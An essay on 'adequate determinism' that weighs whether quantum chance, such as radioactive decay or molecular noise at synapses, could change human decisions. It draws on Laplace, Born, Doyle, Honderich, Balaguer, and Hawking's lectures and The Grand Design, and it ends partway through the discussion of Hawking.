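# Adequate determinism: whether quantum chance makes a difference to human decisions

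## Determinism, quantum chance and how neurons signal

Adequate determinism is a position in the debate over physics and free will. Its supporters accept that some events at the scale of atoms happen by chance, as standard quantum mechanics holds, but they think this chance is too slight, or averages out too well, to make any practical difference to what a person thinks or chooses. On this view, human decisions are as good as determined even if the universe is not strictly deterministic. Judging the view requires some basic physics and neuroscience.

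### Determinism and prediction

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, this means that an exact description of the world at one moment, plus the laws, logically entails the description at every later moment. The description has to cover the whole world because distant things can affect later events nearby. The entry's example is a woman who stays outdoors one evening because a bright star has caught her eye. A month earlier, the light from that star had not yet reached the solar system, so even a perfect description of the solar system at that date would not have settled whether she stayed outdoors.

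The best-known picture of determinism comes from *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, first published in 1814, with a standard English translation from 1902. Laplace (1902) imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every thing at a single instant. If it could also do the calculations, "nothing would be uncertain" for it, and it would know the past and the future equally well. Later writers named this intelligence Laplace's demon. Laplace held that a molecule of air follows its path as strictly as a planet does, and that the only difference is human ignorance. He applied the same view to the will. Laplace thought that if a person acted in one situation and did nothing in another exactly like it, the choice would be an effect without a cause, and that people who believe in such choices have lost sight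 of the reasons that moved them.

Determinism is not a thesis about prediction, though the demon that illustrates it can make it seem like one. The philosopher Karl Popper defined determinism in terms of prediction in 1982, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly separates the two. No intelligence that is part of the world could have the computing power to work out the world's future, even if every event in that future were already settled.

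A deterministic system can still be unpredictable in practice. Born (1954), in his Nobel lecture *The statistical interpretation of quantum mechanics*, described a particle that bounces back and forth without friction between two walls. Newton's laws determine where it will be at any time, given its exact starting speed. If the measured speed is off by a small amount Δv, the error in the predicted position grows as Δv multiplied by the elapsed time. Once the error equals the distance between the walls, the prediction is useless. With walls one metre apart and an error of a millimetre per second, that takes about seventeen minutes. Measuring the speed a thousand times more accurately extends this to between eleven and twelve days. In a chaotic system the error grows exponentially, so the same improvement in measurement extends the useful prediction time by far less.

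Born drew a stronger conclusion. No measurement can give a particle's speed to infinitely many decimal places, so he thought it meaningless to say the particle has an exact speed, and he called the determinism of classical physics an illusion. That follows only if one accepts his principle that physics should drop any concept that corresponds to no conceivable observation. Without that principle, the particle has an exact speed that nobody knows, and its future is determined even though nobody can predict it.

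A deterministic process can also look random. When experimenters control the starting conditions of a coin toss tightly enough, the coin lands on the same face every time. The philosopher Patrick Suppes went further and argued, from theorems about dynamical systems, that for some processes a deterministic description and a chancy one fit equally well, however many observations are made. Others dispute how much follows from the theorems, since closer observation can reveal order that a coarse record hides. Either way, the fact that people are hard to predict is poor evidence that their choices are undetermined, and so is an irregular brain recording.

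### Chance in quantum mechanics

Laplace regarded probability as a measure of ignorance, but in standard quantum mechanics some outcomes can be predicted only as probabilities, even with complete knowledge of the system.

An atom of carbon-14, the radioactive form of carbon that archaeologists use for dating, will at some point decay into nitrogen. The law that governs the decay gives a half-life of 5,730 years but doesn't specify when a particular nucleus will decay. Michigan State University's *Half-Life and Activity*, a chapter of an online physics textbook, explains that a nucleus has a 50 per cent chance of decaying within one half-life and, if it survives, a 50 per cent chance of decaying within the next. A nucleus that has lasted fifty thousand years is therefore no more likely to decay in the next year than one that formed this morning. The probability that a nucleus is still intact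 after a time t is e^(−λt), where the decay constant λ is 0.693 divided by the half-life. A given carbon-14 nucleus has a chance of about four in a trillion of decaying in the next second.

On the standard account there is no hidden clock inside the nucleus. Two carbon-14 nuclei can be alike in every physical respect, and one decays today while the other outlasts the pyramids. This is quantum indeterminacy: the laws give only probabilities for some outcomes, however complete the description of the system. (Several interpretations of quantum mechanics, among them the theory that David Bohm published in 1952, are deterministic underneath, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory* records no consensus on what the theory's success reveals about the world.)

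Chance of this kind still allows very good predictions about large numbers of events. A kilogram of carbon from a living organism contains about 65 trillion carbon-14 nuclei, and about 250 of them decay each second. Nobody can predict which nucleus will decay next. The count in any one second typically differs from 250 by about 16 (the square root of the expected number), or about 6 per cent. Over an hour, the expected count is 900,000 and the typical deviation is about 950, or about 0.1 per cent.

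The Born rule, named after Max Born, is the general rule for calculating quantum probabilities. Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wave function, a quantity that spreads through space and changes smoothly over time according to an equation that involves no chance. Born proposed that the probability of finding the particle in a given place is proportional to the square of the wave function's size there. He took the idea from Einstein, who had tried to interpret the squared strength of a light wave as the density of light particles, and applied it to electrons that strike an atom. The electron wave spreads out from the atom in all directions, like ripples from a post in water, but each electron is detected in only one place. The square of the wave's height in a given direction gives the share of electrons that go that way, but the theory doesn't determine which direction any particular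 electron takes.

The other piece of quantum mechanics that comes up constantly in discussions of the brain is the uncertainty relation, which Werner Heisenberg introduced in 1927 and Earle Kennard proved in exact form the same year:

Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2

Here x is a particle's position along a line, p is its momentum (mass times velocity) along the same line, and Δ denotes the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If an experimenter prepares many particles in the same way and measures position on some and momentum on others, Δx and Δp are the spreads in the two sets of results. The constant ħ, "h-bar", is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds according to NIST's *2022 CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Constants of Physics and Chemistry* (2024). The inequality means that no method of preparing the particles can make both spreads arbitrarily small at once.

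How much this matters depends on mass, because the same spread in momentum means a larger spread in velocity for a lighter object. An electron confined to a region about the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, must have a spread in velocity of at least 580 kilometres per second. For a ten-microgram grain of sand confined to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the minimum is about 5 × 10⁻²¹ metres per second. At that speed the grain would take centuries to drift the width of an atom. The molecules that neurons use to signal lie between these two cases.

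Physicists and philosophers still disagree about what the uncertainty relation means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Uncertainty Principle* leaves open whether it limits what anyone can find out, where the concepts apply, or which properties a particle has at all. For the brain, it matters more that Heisenberg uncertainty is only one of several forms of quantum indeterminacy. It limits how small the spreads of paired quantities such as position and momentum can jointly be, whereas the timing of a radioactive decay is a separate matter of chance. Showing that a molecule's position is sharp enough for all practical purposes therefore doesn't show that no quantum chance affects the molecule.

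### How a neuron signals

Strict determinism can be false in ways that don't matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary world in which particles appear at random, but only once every thousand years within a region a thousand light years in radius. Determinism is false in that world, but the world is still deterministic enough to raise the same worries about free action. Quantum events are not that rare in the brain, since carbon-14 decays all the time in living tissue. If they make no difference to thought, it must be because they don't affect the signals that neurons send.

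A neuron is a cell that passes electrical signals to other cells using charged atoms, or ions. Ions can cross its outer membrane only through special proteins. One class of these, the channel proteins, "form hydrophilic pores across membranes" (Alberts, Johnson and Lewis, 2002, *Ion Channels and the Electrical Properties of Membranes*), meaning water-friendly holes through which ions can pass. The protein changes shape to open or shut the pore. Biologists can observe this in a single channel by pressing a very fine glass electrode against a patch of membrane and recording the current, which jumps up when the channel opens and drops when it closes. According to the encyclopedia article *Ion Channels*, a channel may stay open for less than a millisecond (a thousandth of a second) or for as long as tens of seconds, and its current ranges from less than one picoampere (a millionth of a millionth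 of an ampere) to a few hundred.

A current of one picoampere is about six million singly charged ions per second, or about six thousand per millisecond. Macmillan's biochemistry textbook chapter *Specific Channels Can Rapidly Transport Ions Across Membranes* implies a similar rate. It says that the proteins that pump ions across the membrane move up to several thousand a second, and that channels are more than a thousand times as fast. So when one protein molecule changes shape, thousands of ions move. The opening of a channel is therefore already a modest form of amplification, the growth of a microscopic difference into a larger one.

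The ions move because the cell keeps them unevenly distributed. According to the textbook chapter *The Basis of Electrical Activity in the Neuron*, there is typically more sodium outside a brain cell and more potassium inside it. A resting membrane lets potassium through more easily than sodium, so potassium leaks out, carrying positive charge with it, until the inside is negative enough to hold the rest back. The voltage at which this electrical pull balances the outward leak depends on temperature and on the ratio of the concentrations. At body temperature, a tenfold difference in concentration gives a balance at about 62 millivolts (thousandths of a volt). The membrane voltage of a resting neuron is similar in size, with the inside negative.

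Whether a neuron fires depends on channels that respond to voltage. Signals from other cells raise or lower the membrane voltage. As it rises, sodium channels become more likely to open. Sodium then flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more sodium channels. If the rise is small, potassium leaks out faster than sodium flows in, and the voltage falls back. Past a threshold, sodium flows in faster than potassium leaks out, and the voltage keeps rising rapidly. The threshold is usually ten or twenty millivolts above the resting level, though it varies between cells and from moment to moment.

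The runaway produces a spike, the brief all-or-nothing pulse by which a neuron signals. The voltage swings by about a tenth of a volt and returns within a millisecond or two, as the sodium channels shut and potassium channels let positive charge back out. A push that only just crosses the threshold produces much the same spike as a strong one. The threshold is therefore where to look for large effects of small causes. A difference of a fraction of a millivolt normally vanishes, but in a cell already close to the threshold it can determine whether the cell fires a full spike or none.

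The spike travels along the axon, the neuron's output fibre, to the synapses, where the neuron meets other cells. At most synapses a gap of a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) separates the two cells, and the signal crosses it chemically. The arriving spike opens calcium channels, and calcium, which is far scarcer inside the cell than outside, flows in. Vesicles, small bubbles some tens of nanometres across, sit on the inner side of the membrane, and each holds a few thousand molecules of transmitter, the chemical messenger. Calcium triggers a vesicle to fuse with the membrane and release its transmitter into the gap, generally in less than a millisecond. At many synapses in the brain, however, a spike often fails to open any vesicle.

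The transmitter drifts across the gap in microseconds and attaches to receptors on the next cell. Many of these receptors are themselves ion channels, which open and shift that cell's voltage towards the threshold at some synapses and away from it at others. One packet typically shifts the voltage near the cell's trigger point by less than a millivolt, and the effect fades over tens of milliseconds. A resting cell is ten or twenty millivolts below the threshold, so it usually needs dozens of packets close together to fire. The time from a spike in one cell to a spike in the next is a few milliseconds, so a choice that takes half a second allows perhaps a hundred such steps in a row.

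A quantum event can affect a choice only if it enters this chain somewhere and its effects last to the end. The dispute over adequate determinism is therefore about whether a person would have chosen differently if the quantum events in their brain had gone differently.

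## What adequate determinism claims

### The term and its relatives

The term "adequate determinism" comes from Bob Doyle, a Harvard astronomer who writes on free will. In *The Two-Stage Model to the Problem of Free Will* (2013), he uses it for decisions in which some low level of indeterminism may remain but is "statistically irrelevant". The idea is part of his attempt at a middle position between a rigidly fixed universe and one governed by chance. According to Harvard Magazine's *Two Steps to Free Will* (2012), Doyle thinks philosophers have wrongly framed the problem as a choice between those two.

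Doyle has two general reasons for expecting this. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent random events settles close to a stable value. By the correspondence principle, the predictions of quantum mechanics approach those of classical physics as systems get larger. *The Physics of Free Will*, a chapter on Doyle's website Information Philosopher, gives the example of radioactive decay. The time of the next decay is indeterminate, but the number of nuclei that have decayed after one half-life is adequately determined. Doyle adds that evolution has probably built enough redundancy into the brain to suppress noise, perhaps with something like the error correction in computers.

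Doyle applies the term "adequate determinism" to the large-scale physical world in general, but within the mind he applies it only to weighing options and carrying out a decision. He thinks that noise in the brain, some of it quantum, helps to supply the options. On his theory, different quantum events could therefore have given someone a different idea and led to a different action. Anyone who uses the term to mean that quantum chance makes no difference to human choices is claiming more than Doyle does.

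Ted Honderich, a philosopher at University College London, had already defended the broader claim in *How Free Are You?* (2002), under the name "near-determinism" or "determinism-where-it-matters". Caruso (2018) reports in *Origination, Moral Responsibility, and Life-Hopes* that Honderich allows that there may be indeterminism among the smallest particles, but holds that causal laws govern choices, actions "and even ordinary electrochemical activity in our brains". According to Russell (2017) in *Free Will and Affirmation*, this view rests on the physical claim that nothing amplifies small-scale indeterminism to the large scale. For Honderich this is a fallback position, because he doubts that quantum chance exists, whereas Doyle is sure that it exists and thinks free will depends on it.

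*Reframing the Free Will Debate* (Potter, Ellis and Mitchell, 2025) lists other philosophers' names for similar views, including "almost causal determinism" (John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza), "neural-level determinism" (Derk Pereboom) and "hard-enough determinism" (Gregg Caruso). These views differ slightly in meaning. Fischer and Ravizza describe large-scale events as very close to being determined, which is a matter of degree, whereas Daniel Dennett, in one formulation, describes human decisions and acts as "all themselves determined". Potter and colleagues also classify as near-determinism the view that quantum events are occasionally amplified and interrupt an otherwise deterministic chain of brain events. That view is incompatible with adequate determinism if the interruptions change what people choose.

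Popular encyclopedias also confuse two separate ideas, decoherence and averaging. They usually define adequate determinism as the view that quantum indeterminacy is negligible for most large-scale events because of decoherence, and that random quantum events "average out" in large numbers. Decoherence is the rapid loss of interference between a system's alternative quantum states through contact with its surroundings. It can happen to a single atom, which leaves nothing to average. Averaging happens without quantum mechanics too, since in 10,000 tosses of an ordinary coin, the share of heads typically falls within half a percentage point of 50 per cent. An argument from decoherence must therefore work without averaging, and vice versa, and Potter and colleagues rightly treat the two separately.

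### Three readings

The claim that choices are "as good as determined" can mean at least three things:

- (a) **Near-certainty.** Given the complete physical state of the world shortly beforehand, every choice has a probability close to 1.
- (b) **No difference.** No choice would have gone differently if quantum events had gone differently.
- (c) **Classical prediction.** A model of the brain that leaves out quantum mechanics predicts choices as well as any model could.

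Near-certainty is close to what Balaguer (2009), in *Why there are no good arguments for any interesting version of determinism*, calls virtual determinism, the view that in every large-scale situation, prior circumstances and the laws make one particular outcome overwhelmingly likely. Honderich's denial of amplification is a version of the no-difference claim. Doyle often has prediction in mind. For example, Information Philosopher's *Determinism* describes adequate determinism as good enough to forecast eclipses for the next thousand years.

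The near-certainty and no-difference readings both need a time limit. Over a lifetime, quantum events surely change choices. Cosmic rays cause genetic mutations, for example, and a mutation that leads to cancer changes what a person later does. Defenders of adequate determinism can accept this, because their claim is about the seconds or minutes in which someone makes up their mind, with everything before that held fixed.

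A classical model with a noise term gives the clearest case in which one reading can be true while others are false. Suppose a single number represents how far a person leans towards tea or coffee. At each step the number moves a little towards the option with the stronger reasons, plus or minus a random amount, and the person chooses a drink when the number reaches the limit on that drink's side. Nothing in the model is quantum mechanical, yet it might fit the person's behaviour as well as any model could, in which case classical prediction holds. But if the reasons are evenly matched, the model gives each drink a probability of one half. If the random term represents real chance, near-certainty is false, and if that chance comes from quantum events, the no-difference claim is false too. If the term represents only unmeasured molecular details, both claims could still be true. If Suppes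 is right that a deterministic description and a chancy one can fit equally well, observation may not settle which of these the term represents.

An outcome can also be nearly certain even when classical models can't predict it in practice. For example, a quantum computer can run a calculation whose answer is almost certain, even though no ordinary computer could reproduce it in a reasonable time. If brains worked that way, choices might be nearly certain but impossible to predict with any practical classical model. Few people think brains do work that way, but the possibility shows that quantum mechanics can matter to a process without making its result noticeably random.

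Chance can be very unlikely to change any single choice and still be almost certain to change at least one in a long series. Suppose a person makes 10,000 choices, which takes about eleven months at thirty a day, and each has a probability of 0.999 of going the way the person's prior state favours. On average, 10 will go the other way. If the choices are independent, the probability that all 10,000 go the favoured way is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000. Whether the exceptions matter depends on which choices they are, since ordering a different soup matters less than turning down a job.

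An average of 0.999 is also consistent with a very different pattern. Suppose that 9,980 of the 10,000 choices have a probability of exactly 1 and the remaining 20 are even splits. The expected number of exceptions is again 10, but they all fall among the 20 near-ties, where small disturbances can settle the decision. Near-certainty then holds on average but not for every choice. Balaguer's argument depends on this kind of pattern because it concerns "torn decisions", in which a person feels that the reasons for two or more options are tied and chooses anyway. He accepts that a choice with a clearly best option may be fully determined, so a high average across all choices would not count against his view.

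The no-difference claim bears most directly on the dispute because it concerns the effect of quantum chance itself. A single exception would refute the strict version, so it is more useful to ask how often, and in what kinds of choice, different quantum events would have produced a different decision.

### Three test cases

A digital computer comes close to satisfying all three readings. A memory cell typically stores a bit as a charge of many thousands of electrons, so a few more or fewer make no difference. Logic circuits also restore slightly drifted voltages to a clean 0 or 1, which stops small errors from building up. An engineer can predict a program's output from its code and input without knowing any quantum mechanics, even though transistors depend on quantum mechanics to work. In rare cases, a particle from radioactive decay or a cosmic ray flips a stored bit, and error-correcting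 memory repairs most such flips. Doyle in effect thinks that the part of the mind that makes decisions resembles a computer in this respect.

A Geiger counter wired to a lamp behaves differently. The counter contains a gas at high voltage, and one particle from a decaying nucleus can set off an avalanche of charge that registers as a click. Suppose the lamp lights if the counter clicks at least once in the next second, and the radioactive source averages 0.693 clicks per second. The probability of no click is e^(−0.693), or one half, so the lamp has an even chance of lighting. Near-certainty fails, and so does the no-difference claim, because the lamp, if it lit, would have stayed dark if the nuclei had decayed differently. A classical circuit model with a random input still gives the best available prediction, a fifty-fifty chance.

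The lamp contains an enormous number of atoms, so size alone doesn't protect an object from quantum chance. Protection depends on how the object's parts are connected. Suppose the lamp had a source that averaged 250 clicks per second and was rewired to light only if an hour's count exceeded 800,000. As with the kilogram of carbon, the hourly count would almost never stray far from its average, here 900,000, so the lamp would be practically certain to light. The decays would be as random as before, but the outcome would depend on their total rather than on any single one.

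If standard quantum mechanics is right about radioactive decay, every click of a Geiger counter is a large-scale undetermined event. This is a problem for an argument in the *Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Determinism and Freedom*. The entry finds no sign of indeterminism in the large-scale physical world. It concludes that small-scale indeterminism either has no large-scale effects, and so doesn't matter to human choice, or doesn't exist, because it would have such effects if it did. The argument works only for someone who already believes that hidden causes fix the timing of decays. Information Philosopher's *Adequate Determinism* is more careful. It accepts that Geiger counters magnify quantum uncertainty and maintains only that such events don't interfere significantly with adequate determinism in general. That may be so, but it leaves open whether neurons also magnify quantum uncertainty.

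The third case is a person who uses a quantum random-number device to make a decision. One such device sends single photons (particles of light) at a half-silvered mirror and records whether each one passes through or bounces off. Suppose a woman resolves to take the train if the next photon passes through and the bus if it bounces off, and then does so. Before the photon reaches the mirror, the probability that she takes the train is one half, and if the photon had gone the other way, she would have made the other choice. The claims of near-certainty and no difference are therefore both false in this case, even if her brain is as reliable as a computer.

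Adequate determinism is therefore false as a claim about all human choices, and anyone with such a device can deliberately produce a counterexample. A defender can reasonably make the narrower claim that, given what reaches a person's senses, quantum events inside the brain make no difference to the choice. The woman's decisions to consult the device and to obey it may both have been determined in that sense. Doyle points out that the eye can detect a single photon, which blurs the boundary between inside and outside a little, but the narrower claim is still clear enough to test.

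### The argument in five premises

Honderich also argues for determinism from experience. In a passage that Balaguer quotes, he writes that he has never known an event to lack an explanation and that no spoon has ever levitated at his breakfast table. He sets choices aside because they are in dispute, but thinks everything else in ordinary life supports determinism. Balaguer replies that ordinary life is full of events whose determining causes nobody has found. For example, two people may be exposed to chickenpox and only one fall ill. Hidden differences between them may explain this, but assuming so isn't evidence for determinism. Balaguer's example of coin tosses is weaker, since a tightly controlled toss is predictable. His example of laboratory instruments that register quantum events is much stronger. At best, everyday experience supports a rule with known exceptions, and we can't tell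 from it whether the brain is one of them.

A better case for adequate determinism has to draw on physics and neuroscience. It needs five premises:

1. The only undetermined events are microscopic quantum ones.
2. At a synapse, the direct effect of quantum indeterminacy is small beside the effect of heat.
3. Decoherence makes neurons behave like classical objects.
4. The random motion of molecules averages out over the large numbers involved.
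5. Nothing amplifies what remains into a different choice.

If all five are true, quantum events in the moments before a decision could have gone otherwise without changing the decision. Potter and colleagues call arguments of this type "Las Vegas arguments", because they are meant to show that what happens in the quantum realm stays there.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. A Geiger counter is a warm object with a vast number of atoms, and it undergoes decoherence like any other such object, but one decay still lights the lamp because the counter amplifies it. Pereboom, as quoted by Potter and colleagues, uses the same comparison. He says that for more than one decision to be significantly probable, the brain would need mechanisms that let small-scale indeterminacy "percolate up", as a Geiger counter does. He defines neural-level determinism as the view that there is enough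 redundancy for indeterminacy to all but vanish at the level of neurons. The fourth premise can't establish this by itself, because averaging applies where many independent events add up, and a neuron's threshold can make its output depend on a small difference in its input.

### Whether quantum chance is the only chance, and whether it exists

The first premise could be wrong. Some undetermined events might have nothing to do with quantum mechanics, or there might be no undetermined events at all.

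The case for other kinds of chance begins with classical physics, which is less clearly deterministic than people often assume. According to Werndl's *Determinism and Indeterminism*, whether Newtonian physics is deterministic depends on what one takes it to include. Potter and colleagues draw on the historian and philosopher Marij van Strien, who found that physicists before the quantum era mostly expected or presupposed determinism and had never established it. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that "we are determinists voluntarily". This history weakens any argument that classical physics has proved large-scale determinism, but it doesn't identify an undetermined classical event in the brain.

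Potter and colleagues also argue that a finite region of space can store only a finite amount of information, so the early universe couldn't have contained everything needed to predict the invention of the iPhone. They think a similar point holds for later states of the universe. But a finite early state doesn't rule out a determined future, because a short rule can generate endless detail. A computer program of a few lines can produce the digits of π for as long as it runs, and each digit is fixed from the start.

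They think indeterminacy is a "pervasive indefiniteness", in which the present state of a complex system never fully fixes what comes next, rather than a set of isolated random events in an otherwise deterministic brain. If they are right, the first premise is misleading because it describes quantum chance as separate events. But we can still ask whether a person would have chosen differently if the indefiniteness had resolved differently, and that is enough for the rest of the argument.

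Whether quantum chance exists depends on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. The equation for the wave function involves no chance, but experiments have single, unpredictable results. The main interpretations differ over how to reconcile these two facts.

*Collapse theories* hold that the wave function sometimes jumps at random to one of its alternatives. In the best-known version, which GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber published in 1986, a single particle undergoes a jump about once every 300 million years on average. In an object with 10²³ particles, about ten million jumps occur each second, and because the particles are linked, one jump gives the whole object a definite position. The jumps have no hidden cause, so the same prior state could have led to a different outcome. If a collapse theory is true, strict determinism is false, and all three readings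 of adequate determinism make substantial claims about the brain.

*Bohmian mechanics* is deterministic. Particles always have exact positions, and the wave function guides their motion. A nucleus decays when it does because of where its particles were, and the outcome looks random only because nobody can know those positions precisely enough. Potter and colleagues write that Bell's theorem, a 1964 result about measurements on pairs of distant particles, seems to rule out hidden variables such as these exact positions. Balaguer rightly calls this false. The theorem rules out local hidden-variable theories, in which what happens in one place can't instantly affect what happens far away, and Bohm's theory isn't local. John Bell himself favoured a theory like Bohm's. Potter and colleagues also cite zero-point energy, the energy that remains in a system even at absolute zero, as a sign that particles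 lack exact positions and momenta. Bohmian mechanics predicts the same energy, so observing it doesn't show whether particles have them.

If Bohm's theory is correct, every choice has a probability of 1 given the complete state, including the hidden positions. The near-certainty claim is then trivially true, and determinism holds without the qualifier "adequate". The no-difference claim still has content, but it becomes a claim about sensitivity, namely that slightly different particle positions, too close for any experimenter to tell apart, would have led to the same choice. Suppes similarly suggested in *Indeterminism or Instability* that phenomena be classified as stable or unstable instead of deterministic or indeterministic.

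The *many-worlds interpretation* drops collapse. Every possible outcome happens, each in its own branch of reality, and the total state evolves deterministically. A person in any one branch sees a single outcome and couldn't have predicted which. On this view, a probability of 0.999 means that branches with 99.9 per cent of the total weight contain the favoured choice and the rest contain another. The no-difference claim becomes the claim that a person who splits into many versions just before a decision makes the same decision in every branch. Potter and colleagues dismiss the interpretation because it doesn't explain why only one outcome occurs. Its supporters deny that only one occurs, and say it appears that way because each observer is confined to a branch. A more serious difficulty is explaining what probability means when every outcome happens.

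Balaguer thinks there is no good evidence for choosing between deterministic and indeterministic versions of quantum mechanics, and that most specialists would agree. The argument for adequate determinism doesn't depend on which version is right. Its first premise can be weakened to say that *if* any events are undetermined, they are microscopic quantum ones. We can also still ask if a difference at the scale of atoms grows into a different choice, whether that difference comes from chance, hidden positions or branching.

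### Determinism at different levels

Adequate determinism claims that particles behave partly by chance but that human choices are nearly determined. Both can be true, even though choices take place in brains made of particles, if determinism can fail at one level of description and hold at another. The philosophers Christian List and Jeremy Butterfield have both argued that it can. A level of description is a way of grouping detailed states together. For example, many different arrangements of molecules count as the same state of wanting coffee.

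A toy system with four detailed states, numbered 1 to 4, shows how this works. An observer who can't tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, sees only two coarse states, A (1 or 2) and B (3 or 4). Under a random law, the system jumps from 1 or 2 to either 3 or 4 with equal probability, and then back to 1 or 2 in the same way. Each detailed step is random, yet the observer always sees A and B alternate. Under a deterministic law, 1 leads to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 back to 1. From A the system sometimes stays in A (if it was in state 1) and sometimes moves to B (if it was in state 2), so the present coarse state doesn't determine the next one.

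When the detailed law is strict, the coarse description is deterministic if any two detailed states that look the same now will also look the same at the next step. When the detailed law involves chance, every outcome it allows from those states must also look the same. Adequate determinism is the claim that brains roughly meet this condition, with choices as the coarse description. Doyle describes the same idea when he says that determinism "emerges" from large numbers of atoms.

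List is mainly interested in the opposite arrangement, where physics is deterministic but a person described in terms of beliefs, desires and options can still have more than one possible next action. He argues that this is possible because several physical states can fit the same description and lead to different actions. If he is right, human choices could be undetermined at the psychological level even in a fully Bohmian universe. This indeterminism doesn't depend on quantum events, so it neither supports nor undermines adequate determinism. A choice might have a probability of one half given everything in a person's psychology and 0.999 given the complete physical state, so the near-certainty reading has to refer to the physical state.

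Biologists and philosophers of biology have had a similar argument about evolutionary theory, which is full of probabilities. In *Is Indeterminism the Source of the Statistical Character of Evolutionary Theory?*, Graves, Horan and Rosenberg (1999) argued that a proposed mechanism by which quantum chance might "percolate up" to living things is irrelevant to whether the theory has to be statistical. Similarly, a psychological or neural model may need probabilities because it leaves out detail, so its success doesn't show that quantum chance affects choices. The existence of quantum chance also doesn't show that such a model is needed.

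## What Stephen Hawking said about physics and human behaviour

In discussing adequate determinism, popular encyclopedias cite the physicist Stephen Hawking's statement that the laws of nature fix the probabilities of various futures, not the future itself. Hawking wrote this about quantum physics in general. He discussed human behaviour mainly in a 1990 lecture and a 2010 book. In them he held that physical laws govern everything people do, that people are hard to predict mostly because the calculation is too difficult, and that it still makes sense to treat them as free.

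### The Cambridge lectures of 1990 and 1991

In April 1990 Hawking spoke to the Sigma Club, a seminar at the University of Cambridge, on the question "Is Everything Determined?" The text appears in his *Black Holes and Baby Universes and Other Essays*. He began by assuming that some set of laws completely determines how the universe develops from its initial state. One problem this raised for him was how anyone could then be free, or responsible for a crime.

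Hawking wanted a test of free will that an outsider could apply. He imagined a visitor from another star and asked how people on Earth could tell whether it had free will or was a robot programmed to act as if it did. He proposed that the visitor has no free will if anyone can predict its behaviour, and he thought unpredictability could serve as an operational definition of free will, meaning a definition in terms of a test.

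Hawking came closest to adequate determinism when he answered the objection that a complete theory of physics would allow scientists to predict human behaviour. He accepted that the uncertainty principle applies to the brain and gives human behaviour some quantum randomness, but he said this is "only a small effect" because the energies in the brain are low. In his view, the real obstacle to prediction is the difficulty of the calculation. Even in Newton's theory of gravity, physicists can solve the equations exactly for only two bodies, and a brain contains about 10²⁶ particles. Nobody could record its starting state without taking it apart. Hawking added that the brain is probably very sensitive to that starting state, so a small change in it could greatly change what the person does later.

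Hawking gave another reason why physics can't be used to predict human behaviour, which would apply even to someone who could solve the equations. A person who hears a prediction may act differently because of it, much as a large bet on a horse changes the odds. This obstacle is limited, because the forecaster could keep the prediction in a sealed envelope until the person has acted.

Hawking gave another Cambridge lecture, "The Future of the Universe", in January 1991, which is in the same book. He made the point about sensitivity more strongly there, saying that the equations governing the brain "almost certainly" behave chaotically. He described chaos in terms of the time a small difference takes to double. He put this at about five days for the Earth's atmosphere, and thought reasonably accurate weather forecasts were possible for about that long, but he gave no figure for the brain.

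### Free will as an effective theory

Physicists can't solve the fundamental equations for a glass of water either. Instead they use what Hawking called an effective theory, an approximation that replaces a very large number of particles with a few quantities. Fluid mechanics ignores individual molecules and treats water as a continuous substance with a velocity, density and temperature. The results are approximate but good enough for designing ships and oil pipelines.

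Hawking suggested that free will and moral responsibility are an effective theory in the same sense. He argued that people can't base their conduct on the idea that everything is determined, because they don't know what the laws have determined. He had noticed that even people who believe in predestination look before they cross the road. He also argued that believing in free will has an evolutionary advantage, because a society whose members feel responsible for their actions is more likely to work together and survive.

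The comparison with fluid mechanics is loose, because fluid mechanics has equations that physicists can relate to the motion of molecules, and they can work out where those equations stop applying. The belief that people are free has nothing comparable, and Hawking conceded that it is "not very good at predicting human behaviour". He also thought the idea of "almost free will" made no sense, and on that basis he argued against lighter punishment for people who commit crimes under stress. This is a strange conclusion if free will is an approximation, since approximations usually work better in some cases than in others.

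An effective theory can also be useful whether or not the underlying events are determined. Fluid mechanics would work just as well if the collisions between molecules were partly random, as long as the averages were the same. So even if Hawking was right that people should adopt the effective theory of free will, we can't infer from this whether quantum chance affects their choices.

His test of free will has a similar problem, because it conflates determinism with prediction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls easy to disentangle. *The Free Will Function* (2012) also objects that "impossible to predict in practice" is too vague a standard, because it depends on who is predicting, by what method and how fast, and raises the question of whether the planets had free will before Kepler discovered the laws of their motion. In his later lecture *Godel and the End of Physics*,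 Hawking (2002) found it comforting that scientists might one day predict the behaviour of a nematode worm, if not a human. By his 1990 test, the worm would have free will only until a computer was fast enough to predict its behaviour.

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) avoids this difficulty. Like Hawking, it replaces the question of free will with one about prediction, but it asks how accurately an outside agent could predict someone's choices in principle, within the laws of physics. Faster computers would not change the answer, but any quantum limit on what the agent can learn about the brain might change it a great deal. Hawking could set quantum mechanics aside quickly because he was asking about prediction in practice, which the number of particles already made hopeless.

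### *The Grand Design*

Twenty years later Hawking returned to the subject in *The Grand Design*, a popular book written with the physicist Leonard Mlodinow. Hawking and Mlodinow (2010) define scientific determinism much as Laplace did and apply it to people. They argue that biological processes follow the laws of physics and chemistry and are therefore "as determined as the orbits of the planets". They conclude that people seem to be "no more than biological machines" and that free will is just an illusion.

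Their supporting evidence comes from brain surgery on patients who were awake. Surgeons could make a patient want to move a hand, arm or foot, or to move the lips and talk, by electrically stimulating the right regions. This is good evidence that desires depend on the physical state of the brain. But it doesn't show that each brain state fixes the next one, because a brain that worked partly by chance could respond to an electrode in the same way.

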